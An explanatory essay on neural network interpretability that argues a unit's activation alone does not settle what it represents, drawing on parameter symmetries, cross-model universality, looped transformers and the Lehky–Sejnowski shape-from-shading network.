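# Why a single neuron's activation does not say what it represents: the role of its place in the network

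## Units, weights, activations and what it means to represent

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a very large number of small arithmetic steps. Each unit, or neuron, performs one of these steps. For each input, it produces one number, called its activation, which feeds into other units. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers that govern these steps, adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs are good, so nobody knows in advance what a particular unit is for. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often start by giving a unit a label, such as "snow" or "French text". Neuroscientists have labelled nerve cells in a similar way since the 1950s.

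Justifying a label for what a unit represents may require looking at more than its activation, which is a single number. The weights that produce the activation connect the unit to other units whose meaning is just as unknown. The unit also has a place in the network, which includes the inputs and units that feed into it, the units it affects, its layer and position, and the activations of the units beside it on the same input. The question is whether someone could find out what a unit represents by studying it alone, or whether its place in the network determines part of the answer, and if so which part.

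### From inputs to activation

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

a = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, b the constant (the bias) and a the activation. The dot product w·x is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. For inputs of a given overall size, it is largest when they follow the same pattern as the weights, so the weights act as a rough template for what the unit responds to. The function f is nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. A simple and common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers could do no more than a single layer of weighted sums.

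Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a small example in *Neuron Interpretation*. A unit receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and no bias. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which add up to 0.666, and the ReLU leaves this sum unchanged. Two other units receive the same inputs but have different weights. One outputs 1.57. The other has a sum of about −3.02 and outputs 0, as it would if the sum were −0.1.

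Units that receive the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Every weight between two layers is therefore an outgoing weight of the earlier unit and an incoming weight of the later one. The formula above contains only incoming weights. A unit's outgoing weights, whose pattern some neuroscientists call its projective field, determine how its activation affects the rest of the network.

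A convolutional image network applies each small set of weights across the whole image, producing a map of activations instead of a single number. Some researchers call the entire map a neuron, while others use the word for one position in it.

### Transformer units and nerve cells

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a matrix called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as this embedding vector. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as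 a shared channel through which the layers communicate. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another, while feed-forward layers, which contain the units, work on each position separately. At the end, another matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's probabilities for the next token.

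Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the feed-forward layer as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where σ plays the part of f. (GPT-2 uses a smoothed relative of the ReLU.) Each unit has one row of W_in and one column of W_out. The row determines on which inputs the unit activates, and the column determines its effects downstream. What the unit adds to the stream is its column multiplied by its activation. Training fixes the column, and the activation sets only how much of it goes in.

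*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) traces this route through a single unit, number 2002 in layer ten of a transformer, whose output column corresponds to the token "around". At layer eight, the experimenters added to the stream a vector pointing along the unit's input row. The unit's activation rose by 24.1 standard deviations, and "around" climbed from rank 1,116 to rank 32 among the model's candidate tokens. When they ablated the unit, removing its contribution, the same vector moved the token only from rank 981 to rank 869. About nine tenths of the effect went through this unit. Across twelve units, the figure was 86 per cent.

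The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no privileged status. Elhage and colleagues point out that the model would behave exactly the same if the whole space were rotated and every matrix that interacts with it were adjusted to match. So a unit's input row and output column are lists of numbers that mean something only in combination with the other matrices on the stream. Multiplying an earlier layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives what they call virtual weights, which show how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote. The stream also carries output from many more units than it has dimensions. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the units that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to one.

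Llama, Gemma, OLMo and other recent model families use a more elaborate unit. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe it as having two input vectors, a gate and a linear input, and one output vector. The activation is Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x), where Swish is another smoothed ReLU. Because the second factor can be negative, the activation can be strongly negative too, and the unit then subtracts its output vector from the stream. Reversing the signs of both the linear input vector and the output vector changes the sign of the activation on every input but leaves the unit's contribution to the stream the same. Whether such a unit shows +5 or −5 on a given word therefore depends on which of these two equivalent versions training happened to produce.

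A nerve cell also combines signals from other cells, and it emits a spike, a brief electrical pulse, when the combined signal passes a threshold. *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications* notes that spikes are identical in form whether they begin with light in the eye or a smell in the nose. Their timing and frequency vary. *Tapping Into the Language of Touch* gives the example of nerve fibres that respond to cooling. Their spikes signal "cold" both because cooling is the most common cause and because of the other nerve cells the fibres connect to.

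### Three claims in one word

The claim that a unit represents snow can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

Saying that a unit represents snow can mean that its activation **correlates** with snow. Feucht and Bau describe how researchers found such a unit in a network that classifies scenes. The researchers marked the regions of each image where a unit's activation was in its top one per cent, had a separate model label the objects in the same images, and measured the overlap. It can also mean that the network **uses** the activation as information about snow. To test that, the researchers removed the unit, and accuracy on the category "ski resort" fell by 9 to 10 per cent. Or it can mean that the unit has snow as its **content**, so that activating on a white beach is an error. Neither the overlap nor the removal establishes this, because a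 unit with the content "bright white ground" could have passed both tests, and its activation on the beach would be correct.

Correlation is the easiest of these to find, but on its own it is a very permissive standard. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that by this standard a person's heart rate represents excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight. Correlation also doesn't pick out a single thing. A cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with an element of some texture. Correlation alone also can't show that a response is mistaken. The fusiform face area is a region of the human brain that responds to faces. Suppose it responded identically to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. Judged by correlation, the region represents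 "face or face-like object" and has made no mistake. Calling the response a mistake requires a further premise, for instance that the region's function is to identify other people.

To show that a network uses the information in an activation, researchers normally have to intervene by changing the activation and observing the effect. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of its nervous system carry information about motion. Intervening on one of them, area MT, changes the monkey's decisions, which is the reason for saying that MT's activity contributes to the task. A layer or brain area can also hold information in a form that a simple decoder could extract but that nothing downstream does. Baker and colleagues call such information usable rather than used, and much research that reports "representations" has shown only that information is usable.

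Even when we know what neural activity is used for, what it represents can remain unsettled. Experiments on frogs identified neural activity that helps them catch prey, but researchers still dispute exactly what that activity represents. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, discuss animals that flee from a dark, looming shape. The activity that triggers the flight corresponds closely to an expanding pattern of light. That pattern is harmless, though, and the animal would have reason to flee only from something dangerous. Baker and colleagues propose requiring a purpose as well as correlation and causal effect, because a purpose defines which cases count as misrepresentation. They also require that the behaviour fail when the activity is absent.

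Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) sets out nearly the same three conditions for language models: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding includes the last condition because some explanations of a model's errors depend on it. If a model wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a researcher might explain that it took "waltzes" for a verb. Whether or not that explanation is true, it makes sense only if something inside the model can be wrong about a word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. On either view, "the network uses this activation"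 and "this activation is about snow" are different statements, and philosophers have rival theories of what would make the second one true.

### The comparison with a compiled program

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Chris Olah, 2022) compares a trained network to a compiled computer program, which consists of machine instructions without the programmer's readable code or variable names. The network's weights correspond to the instructions, its activations to the contents of memory while the program runs, and a unit to a location in that memory. A memory location holds a number, and the same stored byte, 65, may be an age, the letter A or the brightness of a pixel. Which one it is depends on the instructions that use it, which may compare it with a minimum age, print it or send it to the screen.

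Olah writes that a statement such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y are, yet x and y get their meaning from the operations that use them in the program. Networks present the same difficulty. A weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so understanding the weight requires understanding both activations. People can escape this circularity because they generally know what the inputs and outputs are, such as pixels or tokens, and can work inwards from there. In some special designs, such as transformers with only attention layers, one can describe every operation in terms of inputs and outputs and skip the variables in between, but most networks do not allow this.

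Olah offers the comparison as an intuition, and it fits some networks better than others. Most bytes in a program hold one thing, but many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah does not take the comparison as a reason to give up on units. There are far too many possible inputs to examine one by one, and programmers cope with that by dividing memory into variables that can be understood separately. He sees finding the equivalent pieces in a network, whether they are units or directions across many units, as arguably the central task.

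### Why researchers read units one at a time

The approach has had real successes. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and found some that responded to a bar of light at one particular angle. Such cells became known as feature detectors. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, suggested that the strength of a cell's firing may signal the degree of certainty that its "trigger feature" is present, and not simply how bright the light is. Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) summarised the outlook in five "dogmas", which became known as the neuron doctrine. One of them holds that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those that a word symbolises. If that were so, a list of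 what each cell stands for would provide much of a theory of perception.

But Barlow did not think the cells were self-sufficient. In his opening dogma, behaviour depends on the organised pattern of interactions between cells, and the 1969 paper traces the selectivity of Hubel and Wiesel's cells to their inputs. A cell that sums over a well-chosen set of earlier cells responds strongly to a whole bar and very weakly to part of one. A later cell that sums over many bar cells with the same preferred angle but different positions responds to the bar wherever it appears.

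Work on image models revived the tradition. Feucht and Bau recount the discovery of a unit for Spider-Man in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Its discoverers likened it to a cell in the human hippocampus that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. One of the researchers behind that recording has since come to doubt this line of work. Language models also have interpretable units. Gurnee and colleagues compared five existing copies of GPT-2, which differed only in their random starting point, over 100 million tokens. By their measure, 1,253 of the 98,304 units in one medium-sized copy had a close counterpart in the others. Most of these units had a clear interpretation. For example, one activates when the previous token contains a comma, and another activates in medical text.

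Labels of this kind are easy to produce and to check against new inputs, and some of them predict what happens when an experimenter intervenes. In a network that generates pictures of churches, switching off twenty "tree" units removed more than half of the tree pixels. Switching on "door" units at a chosen spot added a door if one could plausibly stand there, but not if the spot was in the sky.

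## What a unit's own weights and activation leave open

Consider a ReLU unit with two inputs, incoming weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. Its activation is

a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

Suppose each input is either 0 or 1. On (1,0) the sum is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, so the unit outputs 1. The sum is −1 on (0,0), −2 on (0,1) and 0 on (1,1), so the unit outputs 0 on all three. It therefore computes "first and not second". A researcher with only the weights and these four outputs can work out that function, but not what the unit represents.

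### The same unit in different networks

If the first input comes from a unit that outputs 1 when a picture contains whiskers, and the second from one that outputs 1 when it contains a beak, the example unit activates on whiskers without a beak. In a collection of animal photographs, that mostly means cats and other mammals. If the inputs come from a smoke sensor and a rain sensor instead, the unit activates on smoke without rain, although its weights, its bias and its response to each pair of numbers are unchanged. If the first input is 1 when whiskers are missing and the second is 1 when a beak is missing, the same unit activates on a beak without whiskers.

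A unit's incoming weights and activation also don't determine how it affects later units. Suppose the smoke-and-rain unit feeds a second unit that opens a building's windows. When there is smoke without rain, the first unit's activation is 1, whatever its outgoing weight. If that weight is +1.5, the activation adds 1.5 to the second unit's sum and helps open the windows, which makes sense if the smoke comes from inside. If the weight is −1.5, the activation subtracts 1.5 and helps keep them shut, which makes sense if the smoke comes from outside.

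In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found units that raise the scores of year tokens such as "1970" and others that lower them. The units that lower these scores activate far more often when the next token is a year. A researcher looking only at activations could easily mistake them for units that predict years.

The weights and bias settle what the unit computes, since a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) is a complete definition, and this rules out a good deal. Whatever the two inputs stand for, the first pushes the sum up twice as hard as the second pushes it down. Some functions are also impossible for any single unit of this kind, such as activating only when exactly one of two inputs is on, where each input is 0 or 1. Activating for either input alone requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Staying inactive when neither or both are on requires b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0,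 which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no weights and bias can meet both requirements.

But the definition is a function of x₁ and x₂, which also need interpreting. In the first layer of an image network they are pixels, and the objection nearly succeeds there because the incoming weights form a small picture of what the unit responds to. Deeper in the network, x₁ and x₂ are the activations of earlier units. One can replace each with its own formula, and repeat this until only pixels remain. The resulting formula is a definite function of the image, but it contains the weights of every earlier unit that feeds into this one, so it describes the unit together with its place in the network. This is the circularity that Olah described for single weights. The substitution also stops at the unit's own activation, so the formula omits the outgoing weight and is identical for the +1.5 and −1.5 versions.

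### Index, size and sign

So far the numbers have stayed the same while the unit's role changed, but a unit's numbers can also change without affecting its role. Certain changes to a network's weights, called parameter symmetries, leave its output the same on every input. If a symmetry can change some property of a unit, we cannot tell from that property alone what the unit represents, unless renumbering or rescaling units can change what a network represents without changing its output.

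**Index.** A later unit receives the sum v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …, where each v is an outgoing weight from the layer before, and the order of addition makes no difference. Two units in a layer can therefore trade places, provided that each takes its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights along. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the proof in matrix form. Let the network be W₂σ(W₁x), and let P be a matrix that reorders the units. Then

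W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

The first step works because σ acts on each entry separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result. The second works because Pᵀ undoes P. A layer of n units has n! such orderings. For one layer of the medium-sized GPT-2, which has 4,096 units, that number has about 13,000 digits. A name such as "unit 2002 in layer ten" therefore gives a unit's location, and only the layer number in it is not arbitrary, because the reordering never moves a unit to another layer.

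**Size.** For any c greater than 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z): if z is positive, both sides equal cz, and otherwise both are zero. So

(v/c)·ReLU(cw·x + cb) = v·ReLU(w·x + b)

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes its activation but not its effect on the rest of the network. With c = 10, the example unit has incoming weights of 20 and −10, a bias of −10 and an outgoing weight of 0.15. On (1,0) it outputs 10 instead of 1 but still contributes 1.5 to its target. The larger activation does not indicate ten times as much smoke or ten times the certainty. Activations of the same unit can still be compared, since an input that doubles the activation in one version doubles it in the other. But an activation of 5 in one unit and 3 in another does not show which unit matters more.

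**Sign.** Some networks use tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). It follows that

(−v)·tanh(−w·x − b) = v·tanh(w·x + b)

and one can reverse all of a unit's signs without any effect on the network. Give the example unit a tanh in place of its ReLU, and it outputs about 0.76 on (1,0), −0.76 on (0,0), −0.96 on (0,1) and 0 on (1,1). After the reversal its highest output is 0.96, on (0,1). A researcher who labels units by their top-activating examples would call the first version "whiskers, no beak" and the second "beak, no whiskers", although the two networks behave identically. The sign reversal in gated units, described earlier, works in the same way.

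*Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) sets out all three derivations, which don't all apply to the same activation functions. Reordering works for any activation function because, as *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) notes, hidden units have no inherent order. Free rescaling needs the special property of the ReLU, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that it fails for tanh and for the similar sigmoid function. Strictly speaking, it also fails for the smoothed ReLU in GPT-2.

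Nobody has a full account of when a ReLU network has symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), some networks have none, and under certain conditions one can recover all the weights from the network's behaviour, up to reordering and rescaling. In the paper's experiments on randomly initialised networks, extra symmetries became more common with depth and less common as the input and the layers grew wider together.

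### Activity without consequences

Another kind of symmetry involves groups of units. Suppose the network contains two copies of the example unit, with outgoing weights of +1.5 and −1.5 to the same target. Both copies respond reliably to whiskers without a beak, each outputting 1 on (1,0), but their contributions cancel, so together they have no effect on the output.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked out how far such additions can mislead. Their main example is XOR, the task of detecting exactly one of two inputs. A single ReLU unit cannot do it, but the example unit and its mirror image, with weights of −1 and 2, can do it together if a later unit adds their activations. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit networks on the task and then modified them, for instance by adding units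 that had no net effect on the output. To compare networks, they measured how alike the whole layer's activations were for each pair of inputs, a summary neuroscientists often use to compare models with brains. These summaries could be nearly uncorrelated for networks that computed exactly the same function, and very similar for networks that computed different ones. Wider networks have more room for such differences.

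These are constructed cases, and ordinary training may not produce anything so extreme. Theiss and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, choosing the version of a network with the smallest total squared weights leaves only one possible summary. For the example unit, the squared weights and bias add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 2.25 = 8.25. Rescaling by c ≈ 0.78 reduces the total to its minimum, about 7.35, and the unit then outputs 0.78 on (1,0). If the outgoing weight had been 6 instead of 1.5, the same rule would have given an output of 1.57. Under this rule, the size of an activation does carry information, but part of it is about the strength of the unit's outgoing connections. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which pushes networks towards this minimum but doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

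### The same weights in many places

The question of what a unit's weights leave open sometimes arises within a single network, because the network uses the same weights many times.

A convolutional filter can detect edges from dark to bright by subtracting each pixel's brightness from that of its right-hand neighbour and applying a ReLU. On a row of pixels with brightness 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, this filter outputs 0, 0.8 and 0. If the bright area begins one pixel further to the right, it outputs 0, 0 and 0.8. Both times the 0.8 indicates such an edge. To locate the edge, we also need to know where the filter was applied to produce the 0.8, which we can't determine from its weights or the value itself.

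A transformer unit reads a different vector at each token position but uses the same weights at all of them. When the comma unit in GPT-2 activates at the twelfth token, it signals a comma in the eleventh, and the same activation at the fortieth token signals a comma in the thirty-ninth. Gurnee and colleagues also found units, mostly in the first three layers, whose activation depends on how far into the text a token comes. These units too have the same weights at every token, so information about position has to reach them through the vector they read.

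Looped language models run the same layers several times on each token, so a single unit has several activations for that token. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn repeats a block of four layers a variable number of times between fixed opening and closing layers. Researchers have recently measured whether a reading taken on one pass holds on another.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, estimated how a small change in the state at each layer and loop alters a later state, averaged over 1,000 prompts. In Ouro, the same layer's effects on the final state were no more similar across loops than the effects of layer pairs overall (average similarity 0.676, against 0.711 for all pairs). When they instead measured each layer's effect on the end of its own loop, the similarity between loops was 0.885, against 0.555 for random pairs. In Huginn, the similarity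 between loops on this second measure was 0.9991. So a layer does much the same thing within each loop, but its effect on the model's answer depends on which loop it runs in.

The content of the states can also change from one loop to the next. Wang and Reid gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". On the first loop, the states in the middle layers corresponded to words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". On the second loop, the states in the same layers corresponded to "Italy".

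Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal states as input, to rank candidate answers by quality. On Ouro's fourth loop, a probe trained on the first loop was 0.11 to 0.21 less accurate than one trained on the fourth, while probes from the second and third loops were not measurably worse. A probe trained on the fourth loop did about as well on the first loop as the first loop's own probe, except at the earliest layer tested, where it was slightly worse. This suggests that the first loop does not store the information in a different form. Kirin's preferred explanation is that the first loop holds the same information weakly, so a probe trained there estimates the direction badly.

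Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) report a compatible result in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. In many of the models they studied, each layer settles towards its own fixed state over successive loops, and its attention behaviour then stays constant. By contrast, *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes less regular models, small transformers that learned to follow a path through a graph by repeating one two-layer block. Intermediate readouts indicated that the algorithm could differ from one loop to the next within a single model. All of this evidence concerns whole layers or directions in the stream, and single units could be more or less consistent than their layers. For now, a label from a later loop seems a reasonable guess for neighbouring loops, but a label from the first loop needs checking.

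### Does the same unit appear in other networks?

If a unit's index is arbitrary, unit 2002 in one model should have no special relation to unit 2002 in another model trained from different random weights. Researchers looking for units that recur across models therefore ignore the index. They run the same text or images through both models and look for pairs of units whose activations rise and fall together.

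Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 in 2024. For each unit, they found the highest correlation with any unit in another copy, then subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of that copy's units, because among thousands of candidates some will be similar by chance. They called a unit universal if this difference, averaged over the other copies, exceeded 0.5. Just over 1 per cent of units in the medium-sized GPT-2 and 4.16 per cent in the small GPT-2 were universal, as were 1.26 per cent in another model, Pythia-160M. The best matches tended to lie at similar depths in the two copies.

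The threshold of 0.5 is a convention, and the result depends heavily on it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis at three points in the training of the small model. At the last point, 5.71 per cent of units were universal with a threshold of 0.5, 11.33 per cent with 0.4 and 2.41 per cent with 0.6. Over 80 per cent of the units that were universal at one point were still universal at the next. Ablating the universal units changed the model's predictions much more than ablating the others.

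Larger models have more units with counterparts in other models, but these units make up a smaller share of the total. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared models from different families, with up to 30 billion parameters, and counted two units as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matches, so the matching share falls by more than half. Untrained networks had few matches and did not show this trend.

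The matching units were also more selective in larger models. One of them, in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, activates on JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activation alone to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages, and it scored 0.98 out of a perfect 1. A unit without a counterpart, which had also seemed to respond to JavaScript, scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random choice.

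*Complete or Sparse* (2026) found the same link between selectivity and recurrence in all twelve comparisons among four image models. It also found the link in nerve cells from the visual cortex of two macaques and, more weakly, in three language models. This is encouraging for people who label units one at a time, at least for the selective minority of units, because a clean label is some evidence that other networks have a similar unit.

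Most units have no such counterpart, but the networks may still have learned related things. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that two models can meet one criterion for similarity and fail a stricter one. For instance, the same inputs may be most alike in both models while the distances between inputs differ. Networks can also share a structure that no single unit or coordinate carries. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random starts. For each pair, it looked for the rotation that best turned one copy's residual stream into the other's. These rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so knowing what coordinate 40 does in one copy doesn't help to interpret coordinate 40 in another. Yet after a rotation, an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct one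 copy's stream worked well on the other's. Without the rotation, its reconstructions at most internal layers were worse than guessing the average.

Those auxiliary networks were sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as combinations of many rarely active features. Researchers often use them because the features tend to be easier to label than units. But autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random start, and found that just 30 per cent of the features were shared. They conclude that such features are a useful way of dividing up the activations but should not be taken as a list of what the model uses. But Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable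 Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the recurring features carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions. The other features often belong to a small group of dimensions that all the autoencoders find but divide differently.

All of these comparisons between units use responses to known inputs, so they reflect everything between the input and the unit but leave out what comes after it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that matching activations show that two features respond to the same inputs, but only interventions could show that they play the same causal role. The same is true of units. If the smoke-and-rain unit has an outgoing weight of +1.5 in one network and −1.5 in another, the two units' activations will correlate perfectly, although one helps to open the windows and the other helps to keep them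 shut.

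## How outgoing connections set a unit's job: the shape-from-shading network

The smoke-and-rain unit is invented, but trained networks also contain units that respond to inputs in similar ways and do different jobs. An early and clear example comes from a small vision network that the neuroscientists Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski built in the late 1980s and trained to infer a surface's curvature from the shading in an image. Most units in its middle layer came to resemble the edge and bar detectors of the visual cortex, although the training images contained no sharp boundaries.

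The shape-from-shading network began with a doubt about how neuroscientists interpret receptive fields. The concept of a receptive field goes back to the physiologist Hartline and covers the properties of the stimuli that activate a cell (Chirimuuta and Gold, *The Embedded Neuron, the Enactive Field?*). After Hubel and Wiesel's recordings, most researchers assumed that cells that respond most strongly to oriented bars and edges serve to find the boundaries of objects. But Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) pointed out in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* that boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in the visual cortex respond this way. The same cells also respond, less strongly, to texture and gradual changes in brightness. If those weaker responses carry useful information, the stimulus that activates a cell most strongly may be a poor guide to its function.

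### The task and the network

At any point, a smooth surface curves most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. The curvatures in these two directions are called the principal curvatures. On the side of a drinks can, one is the curvature of the circular cross-section and the other is zero. Shading depends on both curvatures and on where the light comes from, so the network had to separate the effect of the shape from that of the light.

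Lehky and Sejnowski generated 2,000 images of matte, curved surfaces. The images varied in the direction of the light, the sizes of the two curvatures, the direction of greatest curvature and the position of the surface's centre. Both curvatures always had the same sign, so every surface was either a bump (convex) or a hollow (concave). The light always came from above. Otherwise the task would have no unique answer, because a bump lit from above and a hollow lit from below can produce the same image.

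The network's 122 input units formed two overlapping grids of 61. Each unit compared the brightness at the centre of a small patch with the brightness around it, much as cells in the retina do. One grid responded to brighter centres and the other to darker ones. A steady brightness gradient across a patch cancels out in this comparison, which helped compensate for changes in the direction of the light. The input units fed 27 hidden units, which fed 24 output units.

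The designers decided what the output units represented. They arranged them in four rows and six columns, with each column for a different direction of greatest curvature. Two rows were for the smaller principal curvature and two for the larger, and within each pair one row was for convex surfaces and the other for concave ones. A single output unit's activation was still ambiguous, because many combinations of curvature and direction would produce it. Only the pattern across several units determined the direction, just as the relative responses of three kinds of receptor in the eye determine a colour.

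The hidden units acquired their jobs through training. Their weights started small and random, and a training procedure called backpropagation adjusted them slightly after each image. Sejnowski and Lehky reported that after around 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, and the network also gave good answers on new images. About 20 hidden units were enough for this. The surplus units developed no pattern of connections, and removing them made no difference. The network was better at directions than at amounts of curvature, because the output units' preferred curvatures lay too far apart for their ranges to overlap.

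### Edge detectors that don't detect edges

Most of the hidden units had an elongated zone of positive incoming weights beside a zone of negative ones. Hubel and Wiesel had found the same arrangement in simple cells in the visual cortex. Lehky and Sejnowski reported in a longer 1990 paper that some hidden units responded more strongly to bars than to any of the training images. An experimenter who recorded from one of these units in the usual way, by showing it bars at various angles, would have correctly measured a strong and selective response but wrongly concluded that the unit's function was to detect bars.

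The output units show the problem even more clearly, because the designers had trained them to signal curvature. Sejnowski and Lehky tested these units with bars that varied in position, angle, width and length. The units responded best to bars at a particular angle, responded equally to such a bar anywhere in their field, and responded much less when the bar was too long. Some complex cells in the primary visual cortex behave the same way. Someone who tested the output units only with bars would have taken them for detectors of short bars.

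Lehky and Sejnowski examined each hidden unit's outgoing weights to find out what it did. They proposed calling the pattern of these connections the unit's "projective field", by analogy with the receptive field, and sorted the hidden units into three types.

- Orientation units had outgoing weights that differed strongly between the columns of the output array and little between convex and concave rows. They supplied information about the direction of greatest curvature.
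- Convexity units had weights of opposite sign to the convex and concave rows, and hardly distinguished between directions. They supplied information about whether the surface was a bump or a hollow.
- A few units distinguished the rows for the larger curvature from those for the smaller one, and appeared to carry the relative magnitude of the two.

The relative-magnitude units had circular receptive fields, so their incoming weights were enough to distinguish them from the other two types. Orientation units and convexity units both had elongated fields, and their outgoing weights distinguished one type from the other. All three types appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although the details of the fields varied.

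"Projective field" has a weaker meaning in some later work. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, define it for convolutional networks as the set of neurons to which a neuron sends its output. By that definition, all 27 hidden units would have the same projective field, since each one connects to all 24 outputs. The sign and size of the weights distinguish them. A theoretical paper, *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023), describes each middle-layer unit by a single row of numbers containing both its incoming and outgoing weights, and looks for groups of units with similar rows. A unit's incoming weights determine which inputs it is selective for, and its outgoing weights are related to its choice probability, a measure of how well a cell's activity predicts an animal's decisions.

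Reading a unit's job from its outgoing weights is still an inference, and it requires knowing what each output unit represents. A more direct test would change a convexity unit's activation on a given image and check whether the network's answer shifts between bump and hollow while the direction stays the same. Removing the unit and measuring the drop in the overall correlation would show how much the network relied on it, but not what kind of error resulted.

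### Why a unit's targets shape its tuning

*Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation widely known. The method changes each weight in the direction that reduces the difference between the actual and the desired output. Rumelhart and his co-workers observed that, as the weights change, hidden units come to represent important features of the task, and the interactions between these units capture the task's regularities. In the formula for changing a hidden unit's incoming weights, the change depends partly on the units that receive its output.

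The unit computes a weighted sum z = w·x + b and outputs the activation a = f(z). Outgoing weights v₁, v₂, … connect it to later units 1, 2, and so on. E is the network's error on one input, and δₖ is the rate at which E changes as the weighted sum at later unit k increases. If δₖ is negative, a small increase in that sum would reduce the error.

Now increase the incoming weight wᵢ by a tiny amount. The sum z changes by xᵢ times that amount, and the activation by f′(z) times the change in z, where f′ is the slope of f. The sum at later unit k changes by vₖ times the change in activation, and the error by δₖ times the change in that sum. Multiplying along each route and adding up the routes gives

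∂E/∂wᵢ = xᵢ · f′(z) · Σₖ vₖδₖ

Training moves wᵢ a small step in the opposite direction. The first two factors depend only on what reaches the unit, while the last depends only on where the unit's activation goes and the network's error there.

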